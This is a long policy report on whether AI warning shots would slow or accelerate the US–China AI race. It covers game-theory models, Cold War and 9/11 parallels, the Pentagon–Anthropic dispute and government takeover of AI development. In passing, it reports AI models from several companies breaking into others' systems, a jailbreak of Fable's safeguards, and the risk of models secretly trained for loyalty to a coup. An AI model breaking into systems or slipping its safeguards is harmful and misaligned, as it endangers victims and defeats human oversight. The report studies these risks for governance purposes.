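*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a general rule for when an agreement can hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects to be abandoned will chase a rabbit instead. If W is the value of winning the race and D is the harm from doom, the AI race becomes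 a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The threshold does not depend on how much a country would lose by coming second.

One reader objected that leaders do not decide on behalf of humanity. A head of state or chief executive who expects AI to cure aging may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. For such a person, W could be close to D, and the threshold close to 50%. The teacher replied that government officials, at least, do not yet consider life extension when they make AI policy.

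### A model in which fear helps

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, formalizes a similar idea. In the model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from safety, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a probability x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for everything that could go wrong, from loss of control to war.

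Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain from this is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. Caution is therefore stable when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

With A = 100, B = 0 and x = 0.2, the left-hand side is 30. If both countries estimate c at 20, each accelerates. If a warning shot leads both to raise their estimate to 40, a country with a cautious rival gets 50 by staying cautious and 40 by accelerating, so neither has a reason to speed up.

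But mutual acceleration remains stable too. Once its rival has accelerated, a country bears the cost whether or not it accelerates as well. In the example, it then gets 10 by accelerating and −20 by staying cautious. The cost c is included in both figures, so it cancels out, as D does in Tan's model. Tan therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues about what happens between rivals who are already racing, but not about whether the rivals could end up in any other situation.

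Tan defends this choice by saying that the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. That seems a fair description of 2026. But countries make many decisions during a race and can revise them. Abraham and colleagues also tried a version in which the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. In that version, each country's threat to accelerate permanently if the other cheats can keep both cautious, provided that careful development benefits them enough in the meantime and AGI does not seem imminent.

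The result holds only if both countries learn the same lesson from the warning, each knows that the other has learned it, and each can check the other's pace. The model also assumes that only acceleration is dangerous. If careful development could also lead to catastrophe, slowing down would avoid less of the harm, and c would be smaller.

Abraham and colleagues mention another way a warning could slow a race, though they left it out of their equations. A country that accelerates may cause minor accidents. If these turn the public against AI and stall the country's work, hurrying would no longer improve its chance of being first.

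A third choice, sabotage, would make matters worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other's projects. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but if the game is played only once, both countries choose sabotage. A warning shot might make sabotage easier to justify by convincing one country that the other is reckless.

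### Can one side slow down alone?

Tan and the RAND researchers both assume that one country's caution does not protect it if the other rushes ahead. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two companies continuously adjust their speed, anywhere from a pause to top speed. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows with the gap. The leader can therefore reduce the risk by slowing down alone, at least until its rival catches up.

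Fudenberg and Koh compared racing at full speed with "pacing", in which the leader waits for its rival and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research. The result depends on how dangerous racing is (λ), the speed of safety research as a fraction of full racing speed (g), and how fast a company's profits rise with its own progress (α) and fall with its rival's (β).

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race.
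- If λ is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable and pacing is.
- Between these values, either can last, depending on what each company expects of the other.

In this model, greater danger favors restraint. A warning that raised both companies' estimate of λ could make pacing possible, and an alarming enough warning could make pacing the better choice even if the other company was determined to race.

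A leader's expectations about its rival matter a great deal between the two limits. In one of the economists' examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1 (α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5) and λ is 0.9. A leader facing a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from slowing down until the rival draws level, so it races for an extra 1.5%. If the rival were willing to pace, slowing down would lead to permanent safety.

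Fudenberg and Koh also found two conditions under which a warning would probably fail. The first is that it comes when AI is already far ahead of safety. Companies that pause then give up growth but still face nearly the same danger for a long time, so the leader keeps racing. The second is that companies can hide new models for months before release, which lets a cheater build a lead before anyone responds. At moderate levels of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short. Outside evaluators working within the companies could shorten it.

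Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results may also apply to the United States and China. The comparison is weaker for countries, because a company that loses a race usually survives with lower profits, while Tan assumes that a country beaten to AGI can no longer decide its own future. If governments believe that, they will tolerate far more danger before they slow down. If they expect AGI to arrive gradually, with no decisive winner, Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably more accurate.

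### Sputnik and the missile gap

During the Cold War, alarm sped up a race. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It did no harm, but the rocket that carried it could have carried a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many Americans concluded that their country had fallen behind. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA, and Congress had voted large sums for science education.

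Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, also warned of a "missile gap". American intelligence analysts had predicted that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and Soviet leaders encouraged the belief by boasting. In 1961, satellite photographs helped show that the Soviet Union had only a few ready to fire. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

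Sputnik changed what Americans thought about Soviet progress, but it did little to change how terrible they thought a nuclear war would be. In the RAND model, a country that learns its rival has accelerated should accelerate too, however great the shared harm. The missile gap shows that a country may accelerate because it is mistaken about its rival's progress. Reconnaissance satellites later corrected the mistake, but by then the new missiles had funding and political supporters, so the buildup continued.

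Some AI warning shots are more like Sputnik than a reactor accident, because they demonstrate a new capability. Claude Mythos Preview harmed nobody, but it showed what the owner of such a model could do to an enemy's computers. An accident gives both sides a reason to be careful, whereas a display of strength gives the weaker side a reason to catch up and the stronger side a reason to use its new capability.

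### Did Mythos speed up the American military?

On June 5, 2026, about two months after the Mythos announcement, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders them to adopt AI faster and to make frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several companies. In it, Trump promises the country "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over its adversaries.

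Mythos would be a strong example of a warning shot speeding up a race if it was the reason for this order, and there is some evidence that it was. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that agencies across the government were clamoring for access to Mythos in April, because a model that could automate cyberattacks could also help defend against them. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes Mythos as a major driver of government discussions about AI and cyber operations. Nextgov/FCW (2026) reported that draft documents circulating in May covered cyber threats from Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as well as rules for AI contractors.

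But the timing suggests that Mythos was not the original cause of the memorandum. Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported on April 30, when Mythos had been public for only three weeks, that the memorandum had been "in the works for months". The memorandum mentions neither Mythos nor Anthropic. It blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy and for depending on single suppliers, and it argues that competitors were building military AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* places it in a series of measures that began with an AI plan in July 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

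The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models without limits, explains some of the memorandum's details better than Mythos does. The memorandum bars companies from disabling or altering an AI system that the military depends on without the government's approval. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), two former national security officials connect these rules with the dispute. But according to ThePrint, officials who spoke about the draft in April emphasized that it was meant to replace President Biden's memorandum on the same subject and was not specific to Anthropic or the Pentagon.

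The exceptions in the memorandum show more clearly that Mythos's frightening abilities had made it too useful to give up, even during a feud with its maker. Agencies may keep using a banned company's products for up to a year at a time if national security requires it. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that this would let the National Security Agency, the government's main electronic spying agency, keep using Mythos.

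Mythos therefore probably added urgency to a policy that already existed. It is unclear how much the policy accelerates the race, because the memorandum is mainly about using AI and only partly about building it. It orders work on testing methods, on keeping AI systems controllable and on protecting American models from theft. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. Faster military use could still raise the risk of catastrophe, by putting unreliable systems in charge of important tasks or by making a later pause harder. But stronger protection against theft could lower the risk, and it is too early to tell which effect is larger.

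### Restrictions and talks

China's most visible move that autumn is also hard to interpret. On October 16, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The rules would restrict deploying certain models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps, and they would exempt technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse.

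Controls of this kind can keep dangerous tools from criminals and useful ones from a rival. They do not make Chinese developers work faster. But if they led Chinese laboratories to share less about their most advanced work, American officials would find it harder to judge how close China was to AGI. Similar uncertainty about Soviet missiles helped create the belief in a missile gap. There is also no good evidence that a warning shot prompted the draft, since the United States had already restricted exports of AI chips to China for years.

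Other people called for restraint in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development. News of the Hugging Face intrusion appeared the same month, but the timing alone does not show that the intrusion inspired the statement. In September, Amodei also called for pacing, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the largest companies from competition.

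Tan used three executives, Amodei, Altman and Musk, as examples of people racing because they trusted themselves more than their rivals. They may support pacing now without having changed their minds, because in a stag hunt the same person races when others race and slows down when others can prove that they will slow down too. Until such proof exists, their support commits them to little, since each of them can endorse pacing and carry on as before. The employees' request for tools addresses this problem more directly than a promise to be careful would.

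The two governments have also begun talks on AI. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

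An incident channel could prevent some of the misunderstandings that speed up a race. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, a call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident, not an attack. If both sides reported their failures honestly, it would also be harder for either to believe that only the other's AI was unsafe. But none of these commitments, as the two governments have described them, would let either country check whether the other was speeding up its AI development.

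## Would a warning lead governments to take over AI development, and would that raise the risk?

Neither the United States nor China can yet verify how fast the other is developing AI, but each can control its own companies. After a frightening incident, officials may decide that a frontier model is too dangerous, or too valuable, to leave with the company that built it. A government that took over AI development might slow it down and guard the technology better, but it might also give control to the officials who worry most about a rival country.

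### Forms of state control

Strictly speaking, a government nationalizes a company only when it takes ownership. It has other ways to control AI developers, and most of them are quicker.

| Form of control | Legal basis in the United States | Incident that could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | An act of Congress, with compensation for the owners | A model does enormous damage and its maker cannot control it |
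| A single government-run project | An act of Congress to create and fund it | Spies report that China is close to superintelligence |
| Compulsory orders | The Defense Production Act of 1950 | A company withholds a model that could stop a cyberattack |
| Contract terms | The government's freedom to choose its suppliers, and laws on supply-chain security | A model fails or refuses a task during a military operation |
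| Export controls | Mainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Someone finds a way around a model's safeguards |
| Informal requests | None | A company privately reports a dangerous discovery |

A government can run a project without owning the companies that work on it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, relied on private contractors such as DuPont. A government can also hold a stake in a company without running it, as the United States does with the chipmaker Intel. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that in June 2026 Trump became interested in similar stakes in AI companies.

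The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. It also lets the government collect information from industry, and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that power to make developers report their safety tests. Making a company hand over a model, or give the government first use of a data center, would be much closer to a takeover than a reporting requirement, which leaves the company in charge of its models.

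The last four forms can add up to soft nationalization. The Cairo Review expects US government control to grow in stages. Officials would first demand information, then require permission for some releases, and then draw the companies into classified work. They would consider ownership only if these steps failed or a crisis struck. A Chinese breakthrough or a company's admission that its model is too dangerous to release could speed this up. The military's growing dependence on AI would also increase government control, even if nothing alarming happened.

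### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most aggressive American action of 2026 began before that year's warning shots. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet run such weapons reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI would make possible.

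The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On February 24, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), the government had never applied the supply-chain risk label to an American company.

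As Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief, the Pentagon had relied on two laws, so two courts reviewed its decisions, and they reached opposite results. In August, the California court found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Government lawyers had conceded by then that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military was running it. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other law. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from performing national-security work. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse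 (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

The Pentagon's concern is reasonable because a military cannot depend on a supplier that might object in the middle of a war. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave this uncertainty too little weight. But the Pentagon could have addressed the concern by switching to another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

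The designation was a step toward state control but had little to do with safety oversight. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on the model, including one that existed because Anthropic thought Claude might make fatal mistakes. No warning shot prompted his demand, but the dispute still affects what will happen after later warnings, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that refuses the government. The California court also found that the measures had discouraged people from speaking, and some of those people may know about dangers that the public does not.

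### The controls on Mythos and Fable

The Mythos announcement changed policy. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), the Trump administration had favored light regulation of AI until then. On June 2, the administration issued an executive order on testing new models for cyber risks before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards that passed risky requests to an older, weaker model.

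On June 12, Amazon warned senior officials about a jailbreak that could get around those safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos. The government imposed temporary export controls that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic found it too complicated to block only some users, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

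Amazon had taken its warning to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was following Mythos because large banks planned to use it. No law specified who should decide whether the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic considered it limited, and the government published no evidence to the contrary. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research company FAR.AI, told Axios that the process felt "very ad hoc".

The order's aim was ordinary safety oversight. Regulators recall cars with faulty brakes, and a way to unlock a model that can break into other people's computers is a comparable defect. But a car company can read the safety standard, see the evidence and challenge the recall. Anthropic had an hour and a half, and the order came from a government it was already suing. The Stimson Center notes that this led to suspicion that officials were using safety measures to discipline a company they disliked.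 Even if they were not, other developers could reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the White House would protect them better than strong safeguards.

The Stimson Center also doubts that restricting access helps for long, because openly available models trail the best ones by only six to nine months. It would rather put the time and money into repairing vulnerable software, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the main civilian cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. A government could do both, and a six-month delay is useful if people use it to make repairs. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington can switch off American models without warning, foreign customers may move to open Chinese ones, which nobody can recall.

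### Requests the companies could refuse

The government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 Sol. A delay is a mild form of safety oversight if officials use it to test the model. But a developer that has watched the government try to ruin a competitor may not feel free to refuse. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly now believe that officials expect early access to new models and regular consultation before major releases, even if no law requires this.

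In early December, The New York Times reported a National Security Agency request that would reach further into research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. A small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work. The companies had earlier told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

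Researchers often keep a security flaw secret until someone can fix it, so part of this request was normal caution. But giving the National Security Agency a say over who may do the research would be a step toward state control. The agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it can benefit from a weakness that stays secret and unfixed. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

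### Would the government go all the way?

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as contingency planning. The more direct calls for nationalization in 2026 came from writers outside government, and fear of catastrophe was only one of their reasons.

In August, Schneier and Sanders wrote in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that OpenAI and Anthropic might never make enough money to satisfy investors. They argued that if the companies failed, the government should turn their research arms into something like the national laboratories and run their data centers like water or electricity utilities. They wanted AI to serve the public rather than shareholders. They also wanted to drop the pursuit of artificial general intelligence,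 which they called "fanciful", and stop companies from repeating each other's expensive training runs. These changes might well reduce the risk of catastrophe, although that was not their main purpose. Some readers answered that they did not trust the current government to run such a service for the public good.

Alarm played a larger part in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026). Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not belong to "oligarchs", and cited an Anthropic researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He also suspected that some of these predictions were advertising. The argument for public ownership holds either way, because the public cannot see inside the companies to check whether they were.

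A full takeover would face serious legal obstacles. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June, people were talking about trillion-dollar valuations. To take over only Google's AI research, the government would have to separate it from a much larger business. The Cairo Review also lists disputes over liability, patents and competition law. Researchers could still resign after a takeover.

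Congress could remove the first obstacle with a vote, and it might do so quickly after a disaster that killed thousands of people. After a milder incident, officials would have little reason to attempt a takeover, because contracts, orders and export controls can give them most of what they want. *The Cairo Review* expects private ownership to continue, with the companies increasingly resembling weapons manufacturers.

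China's government has more power over its companies and perhaps even less need to own them. It can already steer them through licensing rules, state customers and its control over computing power. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away the engineers and slow the work that made Chinese laboratories valuable.

### How a takeover could raise the risk

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Futerman had criticized Aschenbrenner's proposal for a state project earlier that year, but here he and Katzke grant its assumptions that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. Together, the two papers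 supply most of an argument that a government takeover would be counterproductive.

After a warning shot, a government that takes over AI development will probably put security agencies in charge, since they have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience handling emergencies. Those agencies exist to defeat adversaries, and they may accept more danger from their own technology to do so. Hegseth's conduct toward Anthropic supports this, though he is only one official. A civilian agency might behave differently, as might a defense secretary who had just seen an AI escape from a military laboratory.

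Security agencies also keep secrets, which cuts off outside scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins only after Hugging Face, one of the victims, had published its own account. If the project had been classified, that first account might never have been published. But private companies keep secrets too, as Google did about its break-ins. A takeover would therefore remove an imperfect source of information, which would matter less if the government project had its own inspectors.

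A state project would then alarm rivals. If China believes that an American superintelligence could disable its nuclear weapons, it has to stop the project or keep up with it. Katzke and Futerman describe the resulting dilemma for the United States. If Chinese spies can steal the model, the American lead disappears. If security is too tight for spies, China may attack the data centers before the project is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. The United States could escape the dilemma only if China did not understand what superintelligence meant, did not know how close the project was, or thought it could still win. If China did not understand superintelligence, there would be no need to race. Katzke and Futerman think the United States is unlikely to keep the project's progress secret, because a huge data center is hard to hide. If China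 thought it could still win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Forethought suggests that China might blockade the island to slow a merged American project.

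Finally, a government takeover of AI development concentrates power within the country. Forethought points out that a single project would have no competitor with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would fall further behind. Whoever ran the project could secretly train the models to be loyal to them, and a small group with loyal superintelligent systems would not need an army's cooperation to stage a coup. If the coup led to a permanent dictatorship, that would be a catastrophe even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

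The premise that a takeover would alarm rivals gives the argument limited support, because much of the danger comes from superintelligence itself, whoever owns it. China would have good reason to fear a superintelligence built by OpenAI, particularly if it expected the American government to take control at the last moment. A takeover adds to the danger only if it makes the work faster, more secret or more openly military. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage. If AI improves gradually and rivals can keep up, they don't need to bomb a data center, but there is also no longer the main reason for a crash project.

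### The case for a takeover

Private competition is dangerous too. A company that pauses to investigate a strange result may lose customers to one that does not. If the government ran the only American project, its managers could stop for six months without losing to a domestic rival. There would also be fewer teams that could let a dangerous system loose by mistake. A government project might also be slow and bureaucratic, which would hurt people waiting for new medicines but help if safety research needs time.

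Forethought accepts that a merger would reduce racing inside the United States but thinks the gain may be small. Regulation could also restrain the companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because rivals examine each other's models and publish research to look responsible. However, the break-ins by models from four companies suggest that competition had not made developers careful enough.

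Theft is another reason to put the government in charge. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could call on the intelligence agencies for help. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* cites reports that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement. If they can get into a company's most closely guarded model, a foreign intelligence service probably can too. But a single project would also be a more tempting target, and Soviet spies got important secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its security.

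A public project could also be more accountable. The heads of AI companies now make decisions that affect everyone, and voters cannot remove them. Congress can question an agency's director and cut its budget, and courts can overrule the agency's decisions, as the California court did. But that ruling came six months after Hegseth acted, and Congress has trouble supervising programs whose details most of its members are not allowed to see.

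The last advantage is that government control could make a treaty easier to carry out. Only governments can sign treaties, and a government that controls its country's one advanced project can promise to stop it and then do so. Inspectors would also have fewer places to visit. Governments could even run a project together, an idea that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores. But a government can also bind a private company to a treaty by passing a law. Katzke and Futerman expect that other countries could detect a superintelligence project from its enormous data centers, whoever owned them. They add that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

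### Questions that would settle it

Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad", mainly because of the power it would concentrate, but it describes this conclusion as very uncertain. Its researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do. Someone who thinks that risk is 50% could accept all their reasoning about coups and still prefer one slow, well-guarded project. Several factual questions matter as well:

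- Would China speed up as much as the United States? If so, merging the American companies would gain no extra time for safety. If China lacked the chips to respond, the American lead would grow and the government could afford to slow down.
- Would an American government with a lead actually use it to slow down? Futerman doubted it in his reply to Aschenbrenner.
- Can the government protect several companies' models as well as it could protect one project's? If it can, security is not a reason to merge them.
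- Can regulation restrain competing companies? The improvised handling of Fable is discouraging, but it shows what happened without a settled process and not what a good one could do.
- Would checks on a single project survive once it had become powerful? Forethought had seen no plan that came close to guaranteeing this.

Before any takeover, governments could learn something about the third and fourth questions by setting security standards for several companies and testing whether they meet them. The last question may stay unanswered until it is too late to reverse the decision to take over. That is a good reason to try weaker forms of control first, unless a disaster leaves no time.

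Forethought thinks how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are. A central project might, for example, only train and test the basic models, then share slightly less advanced versions with private companies that could adapt and sell them. That would keep some competition and limit what the people in charge could hide.

Just Security proposes leaving ownership unchanged and giving a regulator the power to test a model and block its release if it crosses a preset danger threshold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a similar regulatory power shortly before the government used export controls against his company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University, told Axios that there would always be pressure to finish checks quickly if they were tied to a release. She preferred involving a technically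 skilled agency and assessing each company's most capable models every few months, released or not, because staff can misuse a model and adversaries can steal it before its release.

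## What does the response to the September 11 attacks show?

On September 11, 2001, nineteen members of the terrorist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and crashed them into the World Trade Center, the Pentagon and a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Within two years, the United States passed a broad surveillance law, created the Department of Homeland Security and invaded Afghanistan and Iraq. Researchers and official investigators have studied this reaction more closely than almost any other, so it is a good case for studying how alarm backfires.

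### Deaths on the road

Many Americans stopped flying after the attacks, and some of them drove instead, which is much more dangerous per mile. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) estimated how many people died as a result. Americans flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, and 12% fewer in December. Driving had been growing by about 0.9% a year, but in the last three months of 2001 it was 2.8% higher than a year before, and 5.2% higher on rural interstate highways, where people make long trips. The increase faded after about a year.

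Gigerenzer then counted fatal road crashes from October 2001 to September 2002 and compared them with the average for the same months in 1996–2000, when the numbers had barely changed from year to year. He subtracted nine crashes a month because 2001 had already been slightly above that average before the attacks. That left 1,505 extra crashes and, at 1.06 deaths per crash, about 1,595 extra deaths, roughly six times the 256 he counted on the four planes.

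Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, cite a higher figure of 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003. The economists who produced this figure described it as an upper estimate. They controlled for weather, road conditions and long-term trends, and found 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001.

Critics doubted Gigerenzer's explanation more than his numbers. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, a reply to an earlier version of his work, warned of an "ecological fallacy", the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from national totals. Nobody knows how many of the people who died would otherwise have flown.

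Stress may also have made people drive badly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, University of Minnesota psychologists found that the rate of road deaths rose only in the Northeast, near the attacks, where fatal crashes involving drugs or alcohol also rose sharply. Harvard Medical School researchers later found 14.3% more traffic deaths on the day after a mass shooting, which gives people no reason to avoid flying. Deonandan and Backwell (2011), in *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11*, found no appreciable change in the death rate during the 20 days after the attacks, though Gigerenzer's count doesn't start until October.

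A later comparison of all fifty states found extra traffic deaths well outside the Northeast. Driving increased most in states with a lot of highway per person, and deaths rose along with driving. Much of the increase in deaths therefore probably came from people driving instead of flying, and some of the rest from stress.

In Spain, by contrast, road deaths did not rise after terrorists bombed four commuter trains in Madrid in 2004. Spaniards avoided trains for about two months but did not drive more. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism.

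These road deaths were terrible, but they did not make another attack more likely, so avoiding planes was not counterproductive in this report's sense. A similar reaction to an AI incident could be counterproductive. If a frightening story about one company's closely monitored model led its users to switch to an unmonitored one, the risk of catastrophe would rise.

### A trillion dollars

Mueller and Stewart estimate that the attacks led the United States to spend over a trillion extra dollars on domestic security in ten years. About $690 billion of that was direct spending, and the rest was indirect costs such as airport delays. They left out the wars. To judge whether the money was well spent, they used a standard formula:

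benefit = (probability of a successful attack) × (losses from the attack) × (reduction in risk).

They counted only $75 billion a year of government spending as the cost. They assumed that older security measures and a more alert public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed a further 45% of the original risk. For the new spending to break even, expected losses before either reduction would have to be 75/0.45, or about $167 billion a year. That is equivalent to 1,667 attacks a year causing $100 million of damage each (more than four a day), roughly one September 11 a year, or one nuclear explosion in a big city every 30 years. In the years after 2001, Muslim extremists killed 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones.

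This argument is weakest for nuclear terrorism. Someone who thought terrorists had a 4% chance each year of destroying a city center, and that the new spending would nearly halve that chance, could accept the formula and still defend the whole budget. Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of "probability neglect", imagining the worst case without asking how likely it is. The complaint is fair for terrorism, which has a long record. But AI has never caused a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the probability of one from past cases, and informed people give very different estimates.

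Officials could at least have asked how much each measure would reduce the risk, but they rarely did. When congressional auditors requested a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the Department of Homeland Security replied that the study "would place significant burdens on agency resources". The department also ranked possible targets by adding a score for the likelihood of an attack to a score for vulnerability and consequences, when it should have multiplied them. As a result, a target with no chance of being attacked could still qualify for protection.

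Travelers saw airport screening more than any other part of this spending. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that screeners failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover investigators carried mock explosives or banned weapons. One investigator set off an alarm, but the screener who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

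A former head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had called such testers "super terrorists" because they knew its procedures. That excuse does not apply to the tests that Roth (2015), in *TSA*, described to Congress that November, because Roth, the department's inspector general, had sent auditors with no special training to eight airports. The results were classified, but he called them "disappointing and troubling" and said whole layers of security were missing. The screening of checked bags had also not improved since 2009, despite over $550 million of spending. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that checkpoints had again failed more than half the time, and perhaps about 80%.

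Even a poor checkpoint may deter terrorists, because they can't be sure of getting through. Roth thought some screening of every passenger was necessary, since the intelligence agencies had not known about 17 of the 19 hijackers. Critics call measures that reassure people more than they protect them "security theater". Such measures waste money, but they increase the danger only if they displace something better or cause harm of their own. Mueller and Stewart give a possible example of each. The department's focus on terrorism may have increased the losses from Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and by one estimate, airport delays led to 500 extra road deaths a year because people drove short distances instead of flying.

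### Phone records

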